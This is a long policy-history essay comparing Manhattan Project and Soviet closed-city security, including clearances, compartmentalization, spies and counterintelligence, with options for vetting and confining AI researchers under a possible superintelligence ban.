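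Vitaly Ginzburg proposed lithium deuteride, the solid fuel that made a practical Soviet hydrogen bomb possible. But the authorities would not let him join his colleagues at the closed design centre because his wife was living in exile after a political conviction. They let Khariton run the centre even though he had relatives abroad.

Both states set strict clearance standards but waived them for people they could not replace. In a weapons programme, a waiver carries some risk of a leak. Under a ban on superintelligence, the people a government would find hardest to refuse a clearance would also be the most capable of building the banned system.

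### What AI companies and governments do in 2026

Leading AI companies reveal little about how they vet their staff. The Financial Times reported in June 2024 that Google, OpenAI and others had tightened their screening of employees and recruits because they feared Chinese espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) gives a harsher account, in which researchers recommend and hire one another through social networks with almost no thought for national security. Harris and Harris, who run a security consultancy, interviewed more than 100 people for the study. They say that in 2020 they were receiving updates on secret training runs as outsiders. Most of their interviewees are anonymous, so nobody can check much of this, and security may have improved since.

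A company also can't search FBI files as a government can, and state law may limit how it uses what it finds. Under a California statute, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, of an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it's about.

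A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, and lists staff vetting as one form of assistance. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) suggests that agencies could keep the sensitive information to themselves and only recommend whether a company should give someone access. This would be quick, but it would leave the employee worse off than a nuclear physicist, who gets a letter with reasons and a hearing before a judge.

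The US government's existing legal power over foreign staff comes mostly from trade law. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in the United States has legally exported it to that employee's home country. The company needs a licence to share the technology with the employee if it would need one to ship it to that country. Each application covers one person, whose résumé the Commerce Department examines, and the company must keep that employee away from the controlled work until the department decides. Semiconductor and aerospace firms have worked under this rule for decades.

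The rule would leave two large gaps in a ban. It doesn't treat US permanent residents as foreigners, so a Chinese citizen with a green card needs no licence. It also exempts published information, which includes most of the basic methods of machine learning.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used this power to require Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere, access to its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic cut off its own foreign employees and, because it had no way to sort its users by nationality, withdrew both models worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation. Officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at all American laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

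AI models also complicate the rule because they can produce controlled information on demand. An engineer who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon may receive an answer that counts as controlled technology, even if nobody had written it down before. Just Security therefore recommends that companies log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' answers, as well as the documents employees open.

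### Proposals to require clearances

Harris and Harris want the government to clear everyone who works on a national superintelligence project. They would have investigators ask in detail about travel and family, monitor staff communications and inspect personal phones and laptops. They consider the ordinary Top Secret process too slow and too narrow, because it makes little use of data that anyone can buy or find online. They propose that private firms do better checks and that the president recognise the results by executive order. The order would also protect companies that dismiss people who fail. They concede that these measures would slow research and annoy researchers, but believe many of the best would put up with them rather than miss the chance to work on superintelligence.

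Just Security favours graded checks. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about travel, money and contacts abroad. The strictest checks, similar to those for a government clearance, would apply to the few people who could copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or disable its safeguards. They are the nearest AI equivalent of staff in the Human Reliability Program.

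Graded checks suit a company that wants to protect its models. They would be less useful for enforcing a ban, because someone without access to the weights may still understand the training methods. Harris and Harris say that one expert can explain some of the most valuable methods to another in ten minutes.

To require clearances by law, Congress would probably have to make a whole category of AI research secret from the moment it exists, as it did with nuclear weapons research in 1946. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) ranked this last of ten ways in which the US government might control AI. It described the move as very unlikely without a much greater sense of danger, and noted that many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional. The sense of danger has grown since 2021, but the constitutional objection remains.

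Harris and Harris ask what to do with people who fail vetting, but part of their published answer is blacked out. During the war, the Berkeley laboratory dismissed employees whom the Army suspected of spying, and the Army drafted some of them and posted them where it could watch them. A democracy could hardly do that in peacetime. An AI researcher whom the government turns away could also keep working on rented computers, whereas a weapons designer who lost his clearance had to stop.

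### The dispute over foreign staff

The case for excluding some foreign researchers rests more on the risk of coercion than on disloyalty. Harris and Harris report that Chinese security services threaten people through their relatives at home, with consequences ranging from a lost job or refused medical care to imprisonment. They retell one official's story that Chinese students in a Berkeley dormitory panicked during a power cut because they could not make a compulsory check-in with their handlers. A researcher at a leading laboratory told them that well over half of his colleagues were born abroad and that many were Chinese citizens. If a few of these people are under such pressure, a company has little chance of noticing.

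The story about the dormitory is second-hand, and the paper gives no figure for how often the pressure works. It also says that Chinese intelligence pursues American citizens of Chinese descent. If that is true, a rule based on citizenship would miss many of the people at risk, while a rule based on ancestry would discriminate by ethnicity, as the Soviet Union did using the "fifth line" of its personnel forms. The Justice Department's China Initiative of 2018 to 2022 already made many scientists of Chinese origin feel like suspects.

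The counterargument is that the United States owes much of its lead to researchers from abroad. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the country in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Just Security warns that China recruits aggressively and would gain from any policy that pushed them out. It points to a rule for military technology that lets companies judge certain employees by their travel, contacts and business ties instead of their nationality alone. But that rule has limits, because the United States has a general policy of refusing military technology licences for Chinese citizens.

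On the available evidence, checks on contacts and conduct protect secrets better than excluding foreigners does. They cover citizens as well as foreigners, and they don't drive away people who pose no risk. Exclusion makes even less sense under a ban, because a Chinese researcher who loses her job in San Francisco may go home and continue the same work where American inspectors can't reach her.

### Cost, delay and citizenship

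An investigation for a Q or Top Secret clearance has cost $5,890 since October 2025, and DCSA (2025) has kept that price for the year that began on 1 October 2026. According to DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources*, the price fell from $5,596 in budget year 2018 to $4,435 in 2024, then rose by about a third in two years. Inquiries abroad add $990, and many AI researchers would need them. The table applies these prices to the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the leading AI companies and to the 70,000 people who attend the main conferences.

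| | 5,000 people | 70,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation at $5,890 | $29.5 million | $412 million |
| Investigation with inquiries abroad, at $6,880 | $34.4 million | $482 million |
| Continuous vetting, per year, at $83.40 | $0.4 million | $5.8 million |
| Not US citizens, lower assumption (48%) | 2,400 | 33,600 |
| Not US citizens, higher assumption (76%) | 3,800 | 53,200 |

DCSA charges the Pentagon $350 more per case when it also decides the outcome, which would add $1.75 million for the smaller group of 5,000 people. Even with that fee, cost is not a serious objection, because vetting the whole group would cost about as much as 1,200 H100 chips.

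Time is a bigger problem. High-risk federal cases took an average of 148 days from start to finish in early 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. People who work for companies wait longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, gives 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance in the defence industry, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the decision. Most AI researchers work for companies, so eight months is the better estimate for them.

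Researchers with foreign backgrounds could wait much longer. The 148-day average leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which probably includes many people who have lived in several countries. For the investigation alone, the council gives an average of 67 days without the slowest tenth and 82 days with it, so the slowest tenth must have averaged about 217 days (0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 217 = 82). The official figures may also be too low. GAO, the audit office of Congress, has found errors in the government's timing statistics, including a calculation error by DCSA.

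The existing system could absorb 5,000 more cases. *What DCSA Actually Does*, an article on a recruitment site, cites official figures showing 142,000 first-time investigations at the high level. If that is a yearly total, 5,000 would be 3.5% of it and 70,000 would be almost half. If DCSA could do a fifth more of these investigations, or about 28,000 extra a year, it would get through 5,000 in about two months and 70,000 in about two and a half years, not counting the time each case takes to complete. It could go faster by delaying other applicants, but it already has between 121,000 and 152,000 unfinished cases, depending on which of the council's two counts is right.

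Automation may help. DCSA officials claim that AI is cutting background checks from months to hours (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). That can't yet be true of whole investigations at the highest level, which still averaged 82 days in spring 2026. The government also has a poor record with such systems. A GAO official told Congress that its main computer system for vetting was due in 2019 and is now expected in 2027 or 2028 (summarised in House Subcommittee on Government Operations, *Hearing Wrap Up*).

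A citizenship requirement would exclude far more people than the investigators would. Nobody has published the share of AI researchers who are not US citizens, so the percentages in the table are rough. About a fifth of the contributors Scher and colleagues counted work for Chinese companies, which suggests 1,000 of the 5,000, and in the table all of them are treated as non-citizens. The estimate for the other 4,000 is based on the finding that 70% of leading researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. If none of that 70% had US citizenship, 2,800 would be ineligible, and if half of them had it, 1,400 would be. Adding the 1,000 at Chinese companies gives totals of 3,800 and 2,400. The true share could be lower if most of the immigrants have become citizens. The same percentages are even less reliable for the 70,000, who come from all over the world.

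Harris and Harris propose to get around the problem with Limited Access Authorizations, which let some foreigners with rare skills see classified information. But under the executive order that governs clearances, the government may show such people only what it would be willing to release to their own country, which for a Chinese citizen is practically nothing. The order also requires investigators to be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life, which they can't do properly in China without Beijing's help. A president could rewrite the order without Congress, since the Atomic Energy Act doesn't require citizenship, but investigators would still need Beijing's help.

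## Secret laboratories and closed cities

Many scientists cleared for nuclear weapons design had to move to isolated sites. The Americans lived on a mesa in New Mexico, and the first Soviet design centre took over a former monastery about 400 kilometres from Moscow. Fences made it harder for scientists to talk to outsiders and easier for security officers to notice who tried. Isolation also suited the work, because designers needed plutonium, explosives and firing ranges, which they could use only at certain sites. AI researchers can use computers on another continent, so a government would have to rely on rules alone to keep them in one place.

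### Passes, letters and leave at Los Alamos

When the physicist Nicholas Metropolis joined Los Alamos in early 1943, nobody gave him its address. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he followed cryptic instructions to an unmarked room in Santa Fe, where someone behind the door asked whether he was expected. He then had to find a second office, which arranged newcomers' trips up to the mesa.

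One fence enclosed the whole community. Another, 9½ feet high with an alarm and 159 floodlights, enclosed the Technical Area, where the scientists worked. Everyone needed a pass, and badges showed which areas a person could enter. *Guarding Science* (Piccolo, 2022) describes round white buttons for scientists, administrators and their secretaries, and bronze ones for steam plant operators. Despite these controls, discipline was fairly loose. Night patrols confiscated about thirty documents a week, mostly because scientists forgot to lock them up. The physicist Richard Feynman repeatedly walked out through the gate and came back through a hole in the outer fence, until the sergeant on duty realised that he kept leaving without coming in.

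Most private mail for Los Alamos went to P.O. Box 1663 in Santa Fe, an address officials also entered on birth certificates. From December 1943 censors read all of it. Residents could not say where they lived, who lived there with them or what they worked on, and officially they were all "engineers", according to the Nuclear Museum. They posted their letters unsealed, and the censor sealed them after reading so that recipients wouldn't notice, according to a resident's memoir quoted in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Mail Censorship … A (Mostly) Serious Business In Los Alamos*. When Feynman sent his wife puzzles in code, security officers questioned him and asked him to stop. They also read every telegram and listened to some long-distance calls.

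Until the autumn of 1944, Los Alamos residents could leave the area only in an emergency. After that they could make trips nearby, but not to Santa Fe or Albuquerque, and Army intelligence officers watched the surrounding towns. Scientists needed permission from both Oppenheimer and the security office to visit another laboratory. Oppenheimer travelled with a bodyguard and under a false name. Groves (1943), in *Oppenheimer’s Travel Guidance*, asked him not to fly because the time saved was not worth the risk.

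These rules probably did more harm to recruitment than to the physics. Groves had wanted to make the scientists military officers, and gave up the plan only because many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit strongly opposed it. In the 1950s, an official memorandum on nuclear tests in the Pacific advised against censoring workers' letters, on the grounds that scientific staff were already hard to find and better security training could achieve the same benefits. Americans had accepted censorship during a world war they expected to end, and the government did not try to continue it in peacetime.

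The Army lifted the travel limits at Los Alamos within months of the war's end. The fence around Oak Ridge, the uranium town in Tennessee, came down in 1949. Los Alamos kept its gates until February 1957, when the government decided they cost too much. Some residents objected to their removal, citing the "safety of children and grandmothers".

### The dispute over open discussion

Groves regarded compartmentalization as the heart of security, and wrote in his memoirs that it also kept people's minds on their own jobs. He applied it most fully at Oak Ridge, a fenced town that grew to about 75,000 people. Young women there turned dials to keep needles within a set range, without knowing that their machines were separating uranium for a bomb.

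Oppenheimer wanted Los Alamos exempted from compartmentalization, and offered tight controls on outside contact in return for free discussion inside. He opened the laboratory in April 1943 with a long conference, partly because compartmentalization had left the new arrivals ignorant of one another's work. By June, according to the Department of Energy, he had set simple rules. Scientists could read a secret document if it would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could approve access to particular items, and division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with a clearance. Nobody regulated conversation, though Oppenheimer urged people to think before they spoke.

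Groves objected most to the weekly colloquium, where scientists discussed problems from across the laboratory. He complained that they talked too much about the project as a whole, and Oppenheimer replied that the meetings were good for morale. The two men agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade any discussion of production schedules or the engineering details of work at Oak Ridge and the Chicago laboratory, although the bomb designers badly needed to know how much material they would get and when.

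Oppenheimer was probably right that sharing information within the laboratory sped up the work. In mid-1944 the laboratory learned that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simplest type of bomb, which fires one piece of metal into another. Within weeks he had reorganised most of the staff around a different design. That would have been much harder if the physicists had known only their own tasks. Leo Szilard, a physicist at Chicago, claimed after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the project by well over a year in its early stages. But Szilard had fought Groves throughout the war, and nobody can test the claim.

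Compartmentalization also put people in danger. By Feynman's account, the physicist Emilio Segrè visited Oak Ridge and found workers storing uranium solutions without knowing that water greatly reduces the amount needed for a chain reaction. The Army officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and assumed that smaller quantities were safe. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to tell them that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the Oak Ridge plant's safety unless the staff there learned how a chain reaction worked. The officers agreed, and engineers changed the plant.

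Openness inside the fence also let a spy learn a great deal. Klaus Fuchs and a young American physicist, Theodore Hall, both passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos without knowing about each other. Stricter compartmentalization might have limited what Hall could report, but it would have made less difference with Fuchs, whose work on the design required much of the information he passed on.

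### Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70

The Soviet Union hid whole cities used for nuclear weapons work. It founded its first weapons design centre at Sarov in April 1946, and in 1947 officials removed the town's name from maps and documents. Security forces began building a perimeter that summer and had cut the town off by 1948, according to *New Perspectives on Russia's Ten Secret Cities* (Bukharin, Cochran and Norris, 1999). The government renamed the town Arzamas-16, combining the name of a city some distance away with a postal number. It had first chosen Arzamas-60, but worried that the number would reveal the distance between the two in kilometres.

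The restricted area covered 232 square kilometres. Interior ministry troops guarded a double fence around it and further fences around the weapons sites inside. Residents needed permission to come and go, and many never left, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017). Senior scientists had more freedom. Some had flats in Moscow, and Khariton, the chief designer, had a private railway carriage that he could attach to any train. The road sign at the entrance read only "City". *The politics of nuclear cultural heritage in a closed city* (Rindzevičiūtė, 2025) recounts that the state classified the history of the monastery, and that in the 1980s two designers who had grown up in the town realised they knew nothing about its past.

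Scientists at Arzamas-16 could talk less freely than those at Los Alamos. Officials did not trust typists, so researchers wrote their reports by hand and used code words, such as "zero point" for neutron. The historian David Holloway records that in 1949 the physicist Yakov Zeldovich warned Andrei Sakharov, who later helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, that there were secrets everywhere. Zeldovich said Sakharov would be better off knowing as little as possible about what didn't concern him. Many scientists never saw a finished weapon, and some did not know that their research had contributed to one. This secrecy may have done the project little harm at first, because the first Soviet bomb copied a design that already worked.

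Siddiqi (2023) argues in *The materiality of secrets* that the First Departments and similar Soviet security offices mainly regulated knowledge in physical form, as papers and rooms. He calls them a "parasitic bureaucracy" because they had no reason to exist apart from the secrecy system that sustained them.

In July 1954 the government decided to build a second design centre, Chelyabinsk-70, now called Snezhinsk. It wanted to relieve Arzamas-16 of some work and to still have a design centre if a war destroyed one of them. It also wanted the two institutes to check each other's designs, because scientists who cannot publish have few outside critics. About a third of the Arzamas-16 staff moved to the Urals, and by 1957 the new institute was helping to design and test the first thermonuclear weapon that the Soviet Union deployed. The two centres then developed warheads in parallel for some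 missiles. This duplication was expensive, but it seems to have worked, since by 1997 Chelyabinsk-70 had designed about 60% of Russia's strategic warheads in service.

### Prison labour and prison laboratories

About 10,000 prisoners built the original settlement at Arzamas-16. When they had finished, the authorities forced most of them to settle in the remote Far East so that they could not tell anyone about it. Rindzevičiūtė also reports that guards executed a group of convicts who had tried to escape. The workforce was larger at Chelyabinsk-40, the plutonium centre later called Chelyabinsk-65 and now Ozersk. CIA documents quoted in The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* put it at about 60,000 Soviet convicts and 25,000 captured soldiers who had fought for Germany. These are foreign intelligence estimates and may be very inaccurate.

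*Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi, 2021) traces the closed cities' physical isolation and deliberately obscure names to the Gulag, Stalin's system of labour camps. Security officials already knew how to fence off a settlement, control its post and hide its location, and they used the same methods on free employees.

The Soviet Union also ran prison laboratories, known as *sharashkas*. From 1946 to 1955, the secret police ran Laboratory B at Sungul in the Urals, where scientists studied radiochemistry and the effects of radiation on living things (HandWiki, *Laboratory B in Sungul’*, 2022). The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky headed one of its divisions while a prisoner. German scientists worked there from 1947 to 1953, and some of the remaining staff later joined Chelyabinsk-70. Historians disagree about how much the Germans contributed to the Soviet bomb (Oleynikov, *German Scientists in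 the Soviet Atomic Project*, 2000). The design centre at Arzamas-16 relied on free scientists, so prison laboratories are poor evidence that a state can force people to invent weapons.

### Why residents put up with it

The government paid the residents of closed cities well and gave them better food and housing than they could find elsewhere. Altshuler, the explosives specialist, remembered that leading researchers at Arzamas-16 earned very large salaries and that their families lacked nothing. Conditions at the plutonium city were poor until after Stalin's death in 1953. They then improved so much that residents at one point owned two to twenty times as many cars and appliances as the average Soviet citizen. When the government asked residents in 1989 and again in 1999 whether to open the city, they voted to keep it closed. Half of the nuclear scientists said they would leave if it opened.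 The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History takes these findings from the historian Kate Brown.

By 1999 the economy had collapsed and residents valued the fence as protection against crime, so the votes don't show that people had been happy to move there. Some of the first scientists at Arzamas-16 later said they had expected to finish the bomb and go home. A few left to keep their right to live in Moscow. Managers later offered young recruits a Moscow flat and residence permit to persuade them to come. Sarov still has trouble attracting young people from Moscow and hires from regional universities instead.

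Bukharin and colleagues counted ten nuclear closed cities with about 750,000 inhabitants in the late 1990s. About 130,000 of them worked at nuclear sites, and only half of those worked on weapons. *Архипелаг «ЗАТО»* (1997), a Russian population bulletin, put the total at 47 closed settlements and 1.5 million people under the law of 1992, so the nuclear cities held about half of Russia's closed-settlement population.

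The nuclear cities are still closed. Russia had 38 closed cities of all kinds in 2019, down from 45 ten years earlier, but Siddiqi attributes the drop to new administrative definitions. Sarov has just under 100,000 residents. Russians need a permit to enter, and foreigners can hardly get in at all. In the late 1990s, foreigners could visit some of the cities after waiting at least 45 days for permission.

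The government did not admit that the cities existed until 1992, although the United States had been photographing them for decades. Pictures from its Corona satellites, which flew from 1960 to 1972, often showed the perimeters clearly, along with railway lines and most of the reactors and uranium plants. Analysts found warhead factories harder to recognise. Scientists at Arzamas-16 joked about the secrecy, because the city was missing from their own maps even though foreign governments could see it from space.

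### A single guarded AI project

Several writers have suggested that the United States might gather its leading AI researchers into one secret programme. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a project like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans in every cognitive field. That same year, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that a core team of a few hundred people would move to a secure location.

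In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes ways to make a government AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. She suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to take control of the necessary computing power. That would in effect ban frontier training runs elsewhere in the country without nationalising any company, though lawyers dispute whether the law allows it.

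Much of her design is meant to get bad news out of the laboratory quickly. The technical teams, who would be the first to notice a dangerous ability in a new model, would have to report it to the project's leaders, its auditors and a separate group that monitors risk. She also proposes an emergency channel modelled on one that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time for urgent warnings to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Employees could also object formally through a representative who kept their names secret. A board of technical experts would have legal power to stop the training of a new model.

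These proposals address the problem Segrè found at Oak Ridge, where workers handled the material without knowing what made it dangerous, and the people who knew were elsewhere. Strict compartmentalization could cause the same problem in an AI project if one team saw a warning sign that only another team would understand. The case for Oppenheimer's bargain, with strict security around the laboratory and open discussion inside it, is therefore stronger for AI than it was for the bomb, though that openness would also let a single spy learn more.

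A guarded town for AI staff would not need to be large. The Soviet nuclear cities had about 5.8 residents for each nuclear job (750,000 ÷ 130,000). At that ratio, the roughly 5,000 technical staff of the leading AI companies would need a town of about 29,000 people, a third the size of Sarov. Persuading them to live there would be harder. Soviet officials could attract scientists with food and housing because both were scarce outside the closed cities, but leading AI researchers already earn far more than governments usually pay and can live largely where they like.

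### Secure rooms

A government could let researchers live at home and isolate them only while they work. American officials read their most sensitive intelligence in rooms called sensitive compartmented information facilities, or SCIFs. People leave their phones and smartwatches outside. The walls muffle sound, alarms protect the room when it's empty, and the computers connect only to approved networks. Advocates of tighter AI security want researchers at the leading companies to do their most important work in rooms like these.

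Some companies have taken steps in that direction. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had begun to keep some of its technology on offline computers, require fingerprint scans for certain rooms, and limit who could learn about particular projects. During work on one model, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. Groves placed similar limits on what Manhattan Project staff could discuss with each other.

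Secure rooms are good at stopping people from copying files or photographing screens, and disconnecting computers from the network makes hacking much harder. This protection matters because a trained model is only a file. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a cheap portable drive. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

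Secure rooms do much less to protect ideas, which researchers still remember when they go home, as Soviet scientists did after handing in their notebooks. The rooms would also slow the work down, because programmers constantly download shared software, look things up and ask AI systems for help, all of which is awkward without internet access. The delay would immediately set back a state in an AI race. Under a ban, it would matter only for permitted work, such as research on keeping existing AI systems safe.

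### Work without a fixed site

Weapons designers had practical reasons to live near their laboratories. A physicist in Moscow could do theory but had to travel to test it. At Sarov, the southern woods contained sites for experiments with high explosives. Chelyabinsk-70, which the government built 20 kilometres from the existing plutonium complex so that it could use the same industry, had a centre for work on uranium and plutonium and a range that could handle up to a tonne of explosive at a time.

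An AI researcher can work anywhere with electricity and a network connection, and may never visit the data centre that runs her experiments. But the chips are as immobile as a reactor, and a government could order large data centres to accept instructions only from terminals in guarded rooms. Researchers would then have to work in those rooms, where the government could check who was using the machines and what they were running. Nobody can do the largest training runs at home, so for those this could work about as well as the fence at Los Alamos.

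Confining AI research to guarded sites would not work for small experiments, because many of the innovations Barnett studied needed only a single machine. Someone with that machine in a garage would not need to work at a guarded site.

A closed site could even make a ban harder to trust. A government that gathered its best AI researchers behind a fence, perhaps to study safety, would have a team ready for a secret project. Other countries' satellites could find the fence, as Corona found Sarov's, but a photograph of an office block would not show what the researchers inside were working on, so foreign inspectors would have to go in and question them.

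## Counterintelligence: watching people who already have access

Fences and clearances are little use against an insider, someone with authorized access who leaks, steals or misuses information. During the war the US Army assigned about 300 counterintelligence agents to the problem. They stopped Soviet spying at two university laboratories but missed at least three spies inside Los Alamos, whom codebreakers and the FBI identified years later. Later attempts to find spies by testing everyone in a workforce have also gone poorly, mainly because spies are so rare. AI companies now have the same problem. Google took about nineteen months to discover that one of its engineers had started copying its files.

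### How the Army watched its own project

The Manhattan Project had its own detachment of the Counter Intelligence Corps, the Army's branch for catching spies. The detachment started with 162 people in December 1943 and grew to 309 within a year, according to *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project* (Tagg, 2016). Some agents' postings were so secret that only the finance officer who calculated their pay knew where they were. Tagg also reports that the project's security staff carried out 400,000 background investigations.

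The agents saved close surveillance for a few people. When suspected espionage cases increased in 1943, Groves had some agents take undercover jobs in the project's offices, laboratories and plants, where they set up listening posts and went through suspects' files. Permanent surveillance squads followed people outside work with telephoto cameras and hidden recorders, according to the National Counterintelligence Center. They posed as electricians, tourists and gamblers. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, and another worked as a bellhop and was promoted to bell captain within months (Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*).

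The FBI watched the Communists whom Soviet officials used as go-betweens. In the spring of 1943, its microphone in the Oakland home of Steve Nelson, a party organiser, picked up a conversation about the secret work at Berkeley. Soon afterwards, the microphone recorded a Soviet embassy official bringing him money. Army agents also tapped telephones, and censors opened mail, including that of everyone at Los Alamos.

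Agents also recruited informers among the workers. Denise Kiernan's *The Girls of Atomic City* describes how two men asked a young woman at Oak Ridge to listen to her colleagues and mail reports to a made-up insurance company in Knoxville.

The most important scientists had bodyguards. Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and two laboratory directors, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, had agents with them almost continuously, so the agents also knew everyone they met. The guards also drove the scientists, which disguised their real job and reduced the risk of a car crash. Compton's guard, a former Chicago policeman, travelled as his special assistant and joined the local police force whenever Compton stayed at Oak Ridge.

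### What the investigations found

By the end of the war, the project's agents had handled more than 1,000 investigations of possible subversion and over 1,500 cases in which secret information reached someone unauthorized. They had also investigated about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage. These totals come from the official history that Groves commissioned in late 1944, now online as the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*. The Federation of American Scientists quotes them in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*.

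These figures count suspected cases. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) called the 100 espionage cases "confirmed", but the official history describes them as "suspected". The sabotage figure overstates the problem even more, because agents investigated every fire and breakdown without an obvious cause and never traced one to an enemy. Someone, probably a disgruntled employee, did drive nails through the power cables of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. When the first large magnets failed at another Oak Ridge plant, engineers took one apart and found rust and dirt.

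Most of the 1,500 leaks were careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached sermons comparing the energy in uranium-235 with the greater power of God. Agents traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. An employee who talked too much usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. As FAS points out, the official history gives patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers as the main reasons people kept quiet.

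Some of the espionage was real, and counterintelligence agents stopped part of it. Besides the ring at Berkeley, the FBI discovered a Soviet agent in Chicago, an experienced engineer with sources at the laboratory where physicists had built the first reactor. By the time the FBI learned of him in April 1944, he had already sent a good deal of technical information to the Soviet consulate in New York. The laboratory dismissed the employees it suspected. One was a reserve officer whom the Army had called up and posted to northern Canada. After counterintelligence agents found secret papers in his luggage, the Army moved him to the Pacific, where he could not pass on what he knew.

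The Soviet Union already had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb when the official history concluded, from cases like these, that quick action had prevented spies from getting substantial information.

### Four spies the Army missed

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee and Communist, volunteered to spy in late 1941, while he was working on atomic research in Britain. At Los Alamos he joined the Theoretical Division and worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by compressing the plutonium with explosives. British security officers had reports of his Communist past but judged the risk acceptable, and the Americans relied on that judgment. He met his courier only a few times in New Mexico, so anyone watching him would have seen little. American codebreakers eventually identified him through VENONA, a project to read wartime Soviet telegrams. He confessed in January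 1950, more than eight years after he started spying, and a British court sentenced him to 14 years in prison.

Theodore Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos from Harvard, too young to have much of a background to check. He worked on implosion experiments and contacted Soviet intelligence on his own initiative in November 1944. His information was less detailed than Fuchs's but helped to confirm what Fuchs had provided, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history written for the Department of Energy. Soviet telegrams decrypted by the VENONA project led the FBI to Hall in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing under questioning. The government dropped the case because prosecuting him would have meant revealing in court that it had read the telegrams. The public learned about him only in the mid-1990s.

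David Greenglass was an Army machinist who made parts for the implosion experiments. His wife Ruth carried his information to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Greenglass was a committed Communist, but the Army had drafted him and assigned him to the project along with many other skilled soldiers. After the war, Soviet intelligence offered to pay for him to study at the University of Chicago so that he could return to atomic research, but the university rejected him. The FBI traced him in 1950 through Fuchs's courier, Harry Gold. Greenglass confessed and was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who had never worked on the project, refused to cooperate and were executed in 1953.

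George Koval had perhaps the widest view of the production plants. He grew up in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his family in 1932, studied chemistry in Moscow and came back in 1940 as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. The US Army drafted him, trained him and sent him to Oak Ridge, where he checked radiation levels and could enter many of the buildings. In 1945 he moved to a site in Dayton, Ohio, that produced polonium for the device that started the bomb's chain reaction. The Army's background check had missed his eight years in the Soviet Union. He had an American accent and a real American childhood to talk about. He left for Moscow in 1948. In the 1950s the FBI worked out what he had done but kept it quiet, and few people had heard of him until Vladimir Putin gave him a posthumous medal in 2007.

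Others were never caught. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret documents about the project at the Soviet consulate in New York and hurried off. Soviet intelligence wanted to recruit him but never found out who he was. Several more sources appear in the telegrams only under code names.

Most of the spies caught during the war had contact with party members or Soviet officials who were already under surveillance. By contrast, Fuchs and Hall had volunteered, Greenglass worked through his family, and Koval had trained as a spy abroad. According to OSTI, most of the atomic spies acted out of conviction and were not paid. A modern system that watches for new debts and arrests would therefore probably not have flagged Fuchs or Hall. OSTI considers it very unlikely that any security system could have kept spies out, given how many Americans sympathised with communism. The four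 cases support this view, although a proper check of Koval's past should have stopped him.

### How much time the spies saved

OSTI estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. In 1951 a committee of Congress had put the minimum at 18 months. Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet programme, thinks that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without intelligence by 1951 or 1952, which implies that espionage saved about two to three years at most, and more likely one or two. The best evidence is that in September 1951, 25 months after exploding its copy of the American bomb, the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter and much more powerful. That gap could overstate or understate the time saved, because building the copy took up designers' time but also taught them a great deal.

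Other historians think the saving was smaller, because a government can't test a bomb until it has the plutonium. The first large Soviet reactor started in June 1948, and the test followed fourteen months later, about as soon as there was enough material. If Khariton's team could have finished its own design by then, the stolen one saved very little time. Alexei Kojevnikov, a historian of Soviet science, suggests that it mainly spared Khariton some dangerous experiments to find out how much plutonium would sustain a chain reaction. Beria also distrusted the intelligence. He showed it to only a few people and used it to check the other scientists' reports, which limited the work it could save them.

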